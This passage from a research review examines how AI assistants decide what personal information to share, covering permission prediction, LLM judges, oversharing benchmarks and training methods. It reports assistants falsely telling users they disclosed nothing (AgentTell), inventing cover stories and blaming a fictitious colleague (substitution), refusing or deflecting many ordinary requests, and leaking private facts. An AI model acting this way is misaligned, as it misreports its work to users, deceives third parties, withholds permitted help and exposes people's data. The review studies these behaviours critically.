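The researchers tested ARIEL on data from two older surveys, one about smart-home assistants and one about student records. For each person, they used 60 answers as the history and held back 10 to predict. They compared ARIEL with a plain language-model judge that was given the same history and could also answer "undetermined". They scored approvals with the F1 score, which is high only if a system approves most of the requests a person would approve and few others.

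On student records with GPT-5, ARIEL raised this score from 74.4% to 84.8%. The paper's main result is the 40.6% reduction in the shortfall from a perfect score, from 25.6 to 15.2 points. For refusals, the score rose from 83.2% to 89.2%.

Most of that gain comes from leaving hard cases to the user. ARIEL decided only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests about student records and passed back 47%, while the plain judge passed back 2%. On the requests that ARIEL did decide, a version of the plain judge without the "undetermined" option scored 82.0% for approvals, only 2.8 points behind. The rules therefore improve accuracy slightly, and their main effect is that ARIEL asks the user far more often. This is useful because the plain judge did much worse on the requests that ARIEL passed back and rarely asked the user. But having to answer nearly half of all requests still leaves the user with much of the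 work. In the smart-home survey, ARIEL passed back only 24%.

ARIEL's reasons are also easier for a user to check because they consist of an earlier decision, a ranking and a rule. The system can show Nora the message, "You gave this bank your full number for the same purpose, and this is only part of it," and she can object that she regrets the earlier decision or that the ranking is wrong. A language model can also give reasons, but they may not describe how it reached the answer. In one case, the plain judge gave the plausible explanation that a person who let close friends and parents see their contacts would let housemates see them too, but the person disagreed.

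The reasons ARIEL gives can be checked, but they are sometimes wrong. In a sample of 20 errors by ARIEL, ten came from a faulty ranking, often because a recipient such as "housemate" had appeared only once or twice in the history. Five came from putting a value in the wrong place, and five from people who contradicted themselves. Rankings can also change with the recipient. In an example from the ARIEL paper, someone would rather tell a parent their Social Security number than their income, but would rather tell a friend their income than their Social Security number. Nobody has tested whether users would look at the reasons, or spot a bad ranking if they did.

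The design also assumes that every request concerns the same person. It could learn what Nora is willing to reveal about her own health, but it cannot represent that Tom should decide who learns about his separation.

### Whether a model can stand in for a person

An assistant with no record of a user's earlier choices would have to guess what the user would allow. Researchers already use language models to guess what people find acceptable. PrivacyLens, for instance, used a model to judge what messages leaked. *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind the permission assistant) tested how well such judges represent users.

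The researchers took 90 scenarios from PrivacyLens and had GPT-5 write a response to each, instructing it to protect privacy. Each of 94 people rated five responses for helpfulness and privacy, so every response got at least five ratings. Five language models then rated the same responses five times each. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A correlation of 1 means that a model ranks the responses exactly as people do.

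| Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People rating the same response | Agreement | 0.36 |
| One model rating the same response five times | Agreement | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| The five models with one another | Agreement | 0.78 |
| Each model with people's average ratings | Correlation | 0.24 to 0.68 |

The models agreed with one another far more than people did, but they agreed much less with the people they were supposed to represent. Their agreement with one another could therefore easily be mistaken for reliability. A developer who checks one model's verdict with a second model will usually get the same answer, but that is little evidence of what a given user would think.

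People disagreed partly about degree, since they said in 83% of ratings that the response respected their own preferences. Each response also had only about five raters, so the averages are noisy and even an excellent judge could not have matched them perfectly. Still, in 30% of scenarios, at least two people chose opposite ends of the scale when asked whether the response respected privacy norms. Two people found it acceptable for one email to include a temporary password, while others said that nobody should send a password by email.

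The models also made plain mistakes. All five people who read one scenario noticed that it contained credit card details, but Mistral found no sensitive financial information in it. When John was supposed to give Emily tips for finding a job, GPT-5 wrote about their friend Alex's upcoming interview instead. Four of five people saw that the reply didn't answer Emily, but every model rated it helpful in every run.

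Describing the user to the model helps only a little. *PrivacySIM* tested nine language models on the answers of 1,000 people from five published surveys, including the one behind the permission assistant. The models received each person's experience with AI, attitude to privacy and, where the survey had released them, personal details such as age, but none of the person's earlier decisions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted 40.4% of answers correctly, while guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right 48.8% of the time.

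For the permission survey, guessing the most common answer was right 54.0% of the time, and the best model was right 42.7% of the time. Both figures are far below the permission assistant's 85.1%, but the tasks differ. The models in *PrivacySIM* had to choose among all four answers, while the permission assistant only had to separate "always" from "never" and had access to past decisions. The researchers also calculated the most common answers from data that included the people being predicted, which gave guessing an advantage.

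Even so, the results agree with the permission assistant's poor performance when it had no history to use. People's choices in particular cases are much better evidence of what they would allow than who they are or how much they say they value privacy. Stated attitudes alone often predicted answers less well than experience with AI did, and larger models or more reasoning made almost no difference. For a new user, an assistant would do better to start from what most people accept than from a profile based on a questionnaire.

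### Copying a careless choice

All these tests count a prediction as correct if it matches what the person chose, which makes sense only if the choice was a good one. Zhang and colleagues argued for learning informed preferences instead of copying behaviour, and the permission studies show how much difference this could make.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, participants often had to say which data a task needed before they set permissions. When they wrongly believed the task needed something, they shared it 78% of the time. Only 3% of participants never shared more than necessary. An assistant that learned from such choices in daily use would learn users' misunderstandings as well as their wishes, and then apply both without asking.

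Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested the premise more directly in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*. They collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people in the United States and Britain about whether phone apps could use things like the camera, contacts or location. Participants allowed 45% of the requests that were clearly unnecessary for what the user was doing, perhaps because the apps were well known. A model that predicted every decision correctly would score 100% and still allow the same 45% of unnecessary requests.

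Each person had also written a short description of their privacy preferences, which GPT-4o used to decide the same requests. The researchers then showed people some of the model's decisions with its reasons. In 611 cases, the model's decision was the opposite of the person's. People sided with the model in 48.6% of these cases and against it in 42.1%, and were unsure about the rest. They accepted the model's refusal 59.8% of the time when they had first allowed a request, but accepted its approval only 27.3% of the time when they had first refused.

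A well-written reason can persuade people of something false, and Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a convincing explanation from a correct one. But persuasion alone should have moved people about equally in both directions. Those who changed from allowing to refusing mostly cited technical details or the app's functions, so many had perhaps learned something. Some may also have felt that caution was the respectable answer in a study about privacy. Even if only half of these changes of mind were genuine, the software would have been right in a large share of the apparent errors in a test like this.

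Closer personalization can also make a model less safe. Adding people's descriptions of themselves raised the Mistral model's overall agreement with their choices from 67.4% to 69.9%. But for clearly unnecessary requests, the share that the model allowed even though the person had refused rose from 4.4% to 8.8%. Some people described themselves as relaxed but made strict choices, and a model that relies on such a description will share too much.

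### Making the software more careful than its user

The simplest remedy is to require more confidence for sharing than for refusing. Groschupp and colleagues report a setting in which GPT-4o decided 64% of requests and never allowed anything the person had refused. This strict setting must have left nearly every approval to the user, because without any confidence limits the model denied about 65% of requests, nearly the same share. Of the decisions the model made in the strict setting, 30% were refusals of something the person had allowed.

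Refusing requests automatically would be a nuisance for phone apps, because a call without a microphone is useless. It may suit messages better, because a user can add a missing detail later. If the software refused automatically but asked before sending anything sensitive, most of its errors would be reversible.

Such limits are useful only if the model's confidence is informative. GPT-4o was more confident about requests on which people agreed more, but GPT-4.1's confidence showed no such pattern. Wu and colleagues suggest setting different limits for different users and areas of life, and leaving out types of data on which people differ widely. Payment details would be an obvious type to leave out, since their assistant correctly predicted users' choices about them only 59% of the time.

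When Groschupp and colleagues gave GPT-4o examples of each person's decisions, the model's overall agreement with people fell slightly. It became more cautious, making 5 to 7 percentage points fewer wrongful approvals but 7 to 8 points more wrongful refusals. Adding people's written comments raised agreement slightly above its original level.

Users could also inspect what the software has learned. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) presents Narriva, which condenses a person's earlier answers into a short written profile. Narriva rewrites the profile until it reproduces those answers. The profiles correctly predicted up to 87% of new answers in the smart-home survey that ARIEL also used, and took up 80% to 95% less space than the raw history. A profile built to reproduce someone's choices will reproduce the careless ones too,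 but the person can read it and notice them. For example, Nora might see that she "shares health details with clients" and realise that she did so once, in a hurry.

Fawaz and colleagues propose that an assistant should point out such inconsistencies and ask a specific question when a preference is unclear. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* also proposes passing contradictions back to the user, and suggests confirming some decisions from time to time because people's views change. These questions would interrupt users, but one about a pattern could settle many later cases that would otherwise each need a prompt.

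An assistant could also record how the user made each choice. Nora's agreement is good evidence of what she wants if she gave it after reading "Daniel will learn that you are having a hospital scan", but weak evidence if she pressed "always allow" while setting up an app. Matt Robb's permission for Muse shows how far such a permission can be from what the user had in mind. All of these systems give both kinds of agreement the same weight.

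## Training assistants to say no more than the task needs

Predicting what a user would allow is of little use unless the assistant can write a message that stays within those limits. Nora would have needed no marks, prompts or rules if her assistant had written to her client, "I can't make Thursday. Could we meet on Friday at 2?" Some research teams train the model to leave out information the task doesn't need, while others add a check outside the model to stop that information from being shared.

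### How often current models overshare

Three tests from 2026 measure oversharing with no attacker involved. *AgentCIScope* tested 12 combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it on 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. *Capable but Careless* gave 15 models 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the list of office supplies. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) looked for hints of the user's secrets as well as plain statements of them. Five models answered routine requests, such as arranging a hotel, and another model then guessed the secrets from the replies.

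| Test | What counts as a leak | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentCIScope* | At least one protected item reaches the wrong recipient | 32.5% (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) | 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK) |
| *Capable but Careless* | The message contains at least one forbidden item | 13.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 98.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Huang and colleagues, statements | At least one of five replies names the secret | 0.0% (GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 14.7% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
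| Huang and colleagues, hints | The secret is among three guesses from at least one of five replies | 16.2% (Sonnet 5.5) | 37.4% (Muse Spark 1.3) |

The last two rows show results with an instruction to protect privacy. The rates for hints leave out lucky guesses, which the researchers estimated from replies by assistants that had never seen the secret.

Gemini 3.8 Flash has both the worst rate in the first row and a perfect one in the third, so these figures reflect the tests as much as the models. *AgentCIScope* used a model to reword the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and then kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked information. The scenarios in *Capable but Careless* also came from a search for cases that made other models leak. Neither test estimates how often an assistant overshares in ordinary use, though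 both allow comparisons between models. GPT-4's 26% on PrivacyLens in 2024 is not a baseline for any of these figures, because that test used different cases.

On average, the agents in *AgentCIScope* leaked 84.7% of protected personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 29.4% of Social Security numbers and 17.1% of credit card details. Models seem to have learned to recognize facts that look secret better than they have learned to judge who should know what. This offers little protection to someone like John, whose job search looked like ordinary calendar entries.

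It is harder to stop an assistant from hinting at private information than from stating it. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an assistant books a hotel through a work contact for a user with diabetes. It never mentions the illness, but it asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. It could have asked whether the room had a refrigerator without saying why. In the test, a model tries to guess the private information. A busy travel coordinator may never make that guess, so the rates for hints describe what an attentive recipient could learn.

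### Two lists and two scores

To train a model to hold back, researchers need a definition of success. *It Takes Two*, the paper that introduces a training method called SELFCI, divides everything the assistant can see into two sets for each task T. The allowed set A contains the least information that is enough to do the task. The disallowed set D contains the rest, including facts that would be perfectly proper in another message. The ideal assistant completes the task and satisfies this condition:

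π(· | A, D, T) = π(· | A, T)

Here π is the set of probabilities the model gives to every possible reply. The equation means adding the disallowed facts to the model's input should not change the reply. Nora's assistant would write the same email whether or not it had read about her scan.

Three possible emails show why neither completion nor disclosure is enough as a score:

| Draft to Daniel | Proposes the new time? | Reveals something disallowed? |
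|---|---|---|
| "I can't make Thursday. Could we meet on Friday at 2?" | Yes | No |
| The same request, with the scan and Tom's separation | Yes | Yes |
| "Thanks for your message. Have a good week!" | No | No |

The first and second drafts would get the same score for completion, and the first and third would get the same score for disclosure. Real models show similar differences in *Capable but Careless*. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of scenarios, not far above Claude Opus 4.7 at 13.7%. But GPT-5.4 refused or deflected 41.9% of the requests, and it leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted, compared with 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything the recipient needed in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%. Ebead and colleagues similarly point out that a model that always withheld information would score perfectly on three of their four types of simulated conversation but fail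 every legitimate request.

Separate averages for including needed information and avoiding unnecessary disclosure can mislead, because they don't show how often a message does both. If an assistant scores 60% on each, the share of messages that do both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. That share is therefore the best single figure to report.

### SELFCI: one model with two kinds of guidance

*It Takes Two* (2026) starts from invented tasks in which every fact already has a label, allowed or disallowed. The method then works as follows:

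1. The model writes a reason for each label. For Nora's email, it might write that Daniel needs the new time to plan his day, and that her scan has no bearing on when they meet.
2. The same model serves as two teachers. Both see the whole task. One also sees the reasons for keeping the allowed facts, and the other sees the reasons for suppressing the disallowed ones.
3. The model in training, the student, writes a reply without seeing any of the reasons.
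4. At each word or part of a word, the software compares the student's probabilities for what comes next with those of both teachers, and adjusts the student towards both.

Under fixed teachers, this training has the same target as multiplying their probabilities:

target ∝ (keeping teacher)^λ × (suppressing teacher)^(1−λ)

The weight λ sets the balance, and the main experiments use 0.5. Suppose that Nora's email has reached "I can't make Thursday" and, to simplify, there are only three ways to go on. The probabilities are invented:

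| Continuation | Keeping teacher | Suppressing teacher | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "because I have a hospital scan" | 40% | 1% | 8% |
| "Could we meet on Friday at 2?" | 55% | 60% | 74% |
| "Sorry!" and nothing more | 5% | 39% | 18% |

Multiplying the two teachers' probabilities favours outputs that are plausible under both. A plain average would have left the scan with a probability of about 20%. The model withheld information the task needed when trained with only the suppressing teacher, and leaked information when trained with only the keeping teacher.

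A simpler method, based on the ideal equation, is to train the model to write as if it had never seen the disallowed facts. When the researchers tried this, disclosure fell, but a smaller share of replies included what the task needed. They think this happened because removing facts doesn't teach a model which of the remaining ones to use, or why.

The main comparison is with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many replies and learns from a score for each. The score was the share of the allowed facts that the reply included minus the share of the disallowed facts that it included. For Nora's email, a reply that includes every fact scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a reply that includes none (0 − 0 = 0). The model has to learn from these scores alone which words were at fault, whereas SELFCI gives it guidance on every word.

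The researchers tested seven small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of replies by three of them that included what the task needed and nothing disallowed:

| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | SELFCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8% | 64.4% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.3% | 43.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 26.9% | 57.3% |

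SELFCI did better than reinforcement learning on all seven, by 1.9 to 30.4 percentage points. It also took about half the computing time per training step, because it needs one reply per task instead of 16.

After training, the share of replies with all the needed facts fell in four of the seven models, so the claim that privacy doesn't reduce usefulness is too strong. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share fell from 68.2% to 62.2%. The privacy gains were also smaller on unfamiliar tasks. On PrivacyLens, the trained models still leaked in 21% to 47% of cases, and one leaked slightly more often than before training.

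Results were more encouraging in a test with growing memories, which is closer to how people use a personal assistant. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had wrongly revealed about 26% of a user's private facts at least once, compared with 21% for the model trained with reinforcement learning and under 5% for the one trained with SELFCI.

This training depends on labels that someone has to supply. Each fact in the training data is labeled either allowed or disallowed, and the trained model applies the same line to every user. That is reasonable for Tom's separation, but Nora should be the one to decide whether her scan is shared. The evaluation also covered only final replies, so a SELFCI model might still reveal the scan in a search it runs before replying.

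### Omit, generalise or substitute

When an assistant leaves a fact out, the recipient may ask about it. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what the assistant should write then. It defines the task as "information sufficiency", which means giving the recipient enough to act on while revealing as little as possible. A good reply protects the secret, achieves the user's goal, and doesn't look evasive.

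In their example, an employee needs time off for a job interview. The assistant has three ways to avoid saying so:

- **Omit:** ask for the time off and give no reason.
- **Generalise:** give a true but vague reason, such as a personal appointment.
- **Substitute:** give a specific false reason, such as a professional training session.

Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote replies in 792 scenarios, once with each strategy and once with no protection. Another model played the recipient and followed up twice. A third model then read the conversation and tried to infer the private information. The combined score multiplies usefulness, rated from 0 to 1, by the share of private information that stayed hidden, with half credit when the third model guessed only the general category.

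| Strategy | Exact secret recovered from the first reply | Recovered after follow-ups | Usefulness | Combined score after follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 27.4% | 33.6% | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Omit | 9.6% | 17.9% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Generalise | 13.7% | 25.5% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Substitute | 15.2% | 19.1% | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Vague answers held up worst because the assistants moved closer to the truth when the recipient pressed them. Xiao and colleagues conclude that tests of single messages misjudge which strategy is best. Their averages don't fully support this, because omission gave away the least and substitution had the best combined score both before and after the follow-ups. Substitution scored best because its replies were more useful, even though it gave away more than omission.

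Part of the result also comes from the set-up. The researchers told the simulated recipient to follow up if a reply was vague or avoided the point, so vague replies were bound to attract more questions. Substitution had a preparatory step that the other strategies lacked, in which a model invented the false details and rewrote the background notes to fit them. The instructions for omission banned phrases such as "I'd rather keep that private", so the study can't show how well an open refusal would have worked, though many people would choose one.

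Leaving information out works well when the recipient hasn't asked about it, as with John's manager and Nora's client, because nobody notices that anything is missing. The assistant faces a harder choice only when somebody asks why.

### A false answer in the user's name

Xiao and colleagues call substitution "disclosure management" and deny that it is deception. They argue that a manager who must approve time off needs to plan for the absence but doesn't need to know the reason for it. People already use such cover stories. For example, someone fleeing domestic violence may well tell a landlord that she is moving for work. The researchers limit the method to facts about the user and exclude medical, legal and safety matters in which the recipient needs the truth.

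The landlord example is persuasive because the truth could put her in danger. But "I'm at a training session" is a lie, whatever its purpose, and the manager may act on it, for example by counting the afternoon as work or asking for a summary of the course. The paper also appeals to European data protection law, which recognises pseudonymisation, but the law uses that term for processing data so that nobody can link it to a person without additional information kept separately, not for giving an employer a false reason.

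The paper's own example breaks the limits it sets. A user's partner asks about a colleague, James Peterson, who got into trouble for sharing confidential information. The assistant replies, "You mixed up the names", and blames an invented colleague, Michael Torres, for a lesser mistake. The reply makes a false claim about other people and tells the partner that a correct memory is wrong, yet the evaluation gave it full marks for usefulness. The model that judged usefulness received the user's goal, the recipient's needs and the conversation, but no information about which answers were false. A made-up salary would therefore score as well as a real one, and the assistants' instructions gave "My base is $89,000" as an example of a good substitute.

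An assistant that invents facts to protect its user also commits him to a story he never meant to tell. Two rounds of follow-up can't show what happens a week later, when the manager asks John how the training went and John has never heard of it. Muse's "Yep, I'm here!" put Matt Robb in a similar position when a stranger at his door believed it. An assistant should invent facts only if the user has seen the exact words and chosen them. Leaving the detail out or saying something true but general is a much safer default, even if it makes the assistant somewhat less useful.

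### Limits outside the model

Training lowers the chance of a leak but can't rule one out, because the secret is still in the model's input while it writes. Another approach keeps the secret out of that input. In AirGapAgent, which Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues published in 2024, one model selects the user data that a task needs, and the model that talks to outsiders receives only that selection. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes another 2024 design, for filling in forms, in which a supervising model passes on only approved fields and can ask the user about doubtful ones.

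If the selection is right, such a system automatically meets SELFCI's ideal condition, because the writer receives no disallowed facts that could influence it. The hard part is then the selection. If the selecting model leaves out Friday's free slot, Nora's assistant can't propose it, and if the model lets the scan through, nothing else prevents the assistant from sharing it.

*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) runs its check later, when the assistant is about to send data to an outside service. It splits each request into separate values and checks where each one came from, whether the task needs it, and whether this recipient should have it. It then applies fixed rules to keep the value, hide it, or ask the user. For a hotel booking, the software might send the dates, ask about the phone number, and remove the passport number.

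They tested four models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.7 Code, on 120 tasks in travel, shopping and health care. Disclosure here is the share of values that the assistant should have hidden or asked about but sent silently. The figures are averages over the four models:

| Protection | Disclosure, standard tasks | Disclosure, high-risk tasks | Tasks completed, standard | Tasks completed, high-risk |
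|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 76% | 97% | 97% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 4% | 4% | 75% | 69% |
| ArguShield | 9% | 6% | 97% | 97% |

ArguShield's completion rates assume that the user says yes to every question. If the user always said no, about 93% of tasks would still succeed. But the users were simulated, and real people approve many things they shouldn't, as Yan's participants did. About one value in five led to a question, which could soon become tiresome.

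The remaining leaks were mostly minor. On standard tasks, ArguShield let through 55% of the preferences and scheduling details it should have stopped, but only 2% of medical, financial and similarly serious values. For messages, the larger weakness is probably that ArguShield handles each value separately. A booking form has a field for the passport number, but the whole text of an email may count as one value, even if it mentions John's job search partway through.

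Software that edits drafts needs information about the task. In *Capable but Careless*, a separate model removed sensitive material from finished drafts without information about their purpose. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages with everything the recipient needed fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

A better instruction had a larger effect. When the researchers told three models to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing, leakage in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of messages that included everything needed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. General instructions to protect privacy have worked poorly, both in Fu and Fu's test and in the shopping tests described earlier. Telling a model how to decide seems to work better than telling it to be careful. It also costs much less than training, so any new training method should have to outperform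 it. *It Takes Two* prompted models to reason about contextual integrity in all its methods, but it didn't test this instruction.

### Adjusting one model to different users

A company can't easily train a separate model for every user. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* presents REPAIR, a method that changes one model's behaviour while it runs. It acts on attention heads, the small components that determine how much each earlier word influences what the model writes next.

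The researchers gave models a profile with 26 facts about an invented user, along with a policy. One policy allowed only the user's name, and others also allowed contact details, health information or preferences. The model then had to answer a question about one fact or refuse. REPAIR controls the choice in three steps:

1. From a few hundred labelled examples, simple classifiers find the heads whose activity best shows whether the model should answer or refuse.
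2. When a new question arrives, those heads vote on what the policy requires.
3. If the vote is to refuse, the software replaces the heads' activity with their average activity during correct refusals. If the vote is to answer, it only nudges them in that direction, because replacing their activity could erase the fact the model needs to state.

Models often failed to follow a policy given in the prompt. Under the policy that allowed contact details, Gemma 3 4B answered 40.8% of the questions it should have refused and refused 37.8% of those it should have answered. REPAIR cut these errors to 3.8% and 6.7%. Under the strictest policy, Qwen2.5 7B refused 74.1% of permitted questions, and REPAIR reduced this only to 32.9%. Results were weaker for health information, where Gemma still shared 14.0% of what it should have withheld.

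With this method, one model can follow different users' limits on sharing without retraining. So far it has worked only on three small models and on questions about a single fact, a much simpler task than writing an email. Only someone with access to a model's internal workings can use it, so users of a commercial assistant would depend on the company to apply it. The policies also treat "health information" as either open or closed, as Yan's standing rules do, whereas Nora might want her sister, but not her client, to know about the scan.

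### Restraint that the user cannot see

Prompts and marks show users that the assistant has found something sensitive, but a well-trained assistant gives no such sign. When Nora reads an email to Daniel that doesn't mention the scan, she can't tell whether the assistant considered the scan and left it out or never opened her calendar entry. SELFCI's ideal requires the same message in both cases, so the better the training works, the less users can learn from a message about how well it works.

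Experience is also a weak guide to what an assistant will share. A user who finds no leaks in one weekly report has learned little about next week's. *AgentCIScope* ran every task five times. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked on 32.5% of tasks in the first run, but on 46.0% of tasks in at least one of the five runs.

Users also can't rely on asking the assistant what it shared. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) had assistants pick up a private fact on one website and then do a task on another, with an instruction not to tell any website personal details. In one scenario, an assistant that had seen the user's trade union membership had to register the user for a community event, and could do so either through the union or without naming an organisation. Across all scenarios, assistants revealed the private fact through such choices in 61.1% of sessions. In 34.5% of the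 sessions with a leak, they then told the user that they had disclosed nothing. The assistants may not have identified choosing a button as a disclosure, but a user who believed them would trust them too much.

As in Muse's case, a log kept outside the model would be better evidence. ArguShield already records each value, the reason for the decision and the result. An assistant could use such a log to tell Nora, "I left out your scan and Tom's separation." She could then restore the scan if she wanted Daniel to know. Over time, she would also see whether the assistant's judgement resembled hers. The note would still leave out anything the software failed to recognise as sensitive, and she would have one more thing to read.

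Nobody has tested whether such notes help. The studies of SELFCI, substitution, ArguShield and REPAIR included no users who relied on an assistant, and none measured trust. Most of their scores come from language models or from labels that models helped to write, and models used as judges agree with one another more than with the people they stand in for. A company could therefore halve its assistant's leakage rate without knowing whether users trust the assistant too much, too little or about the right amount.
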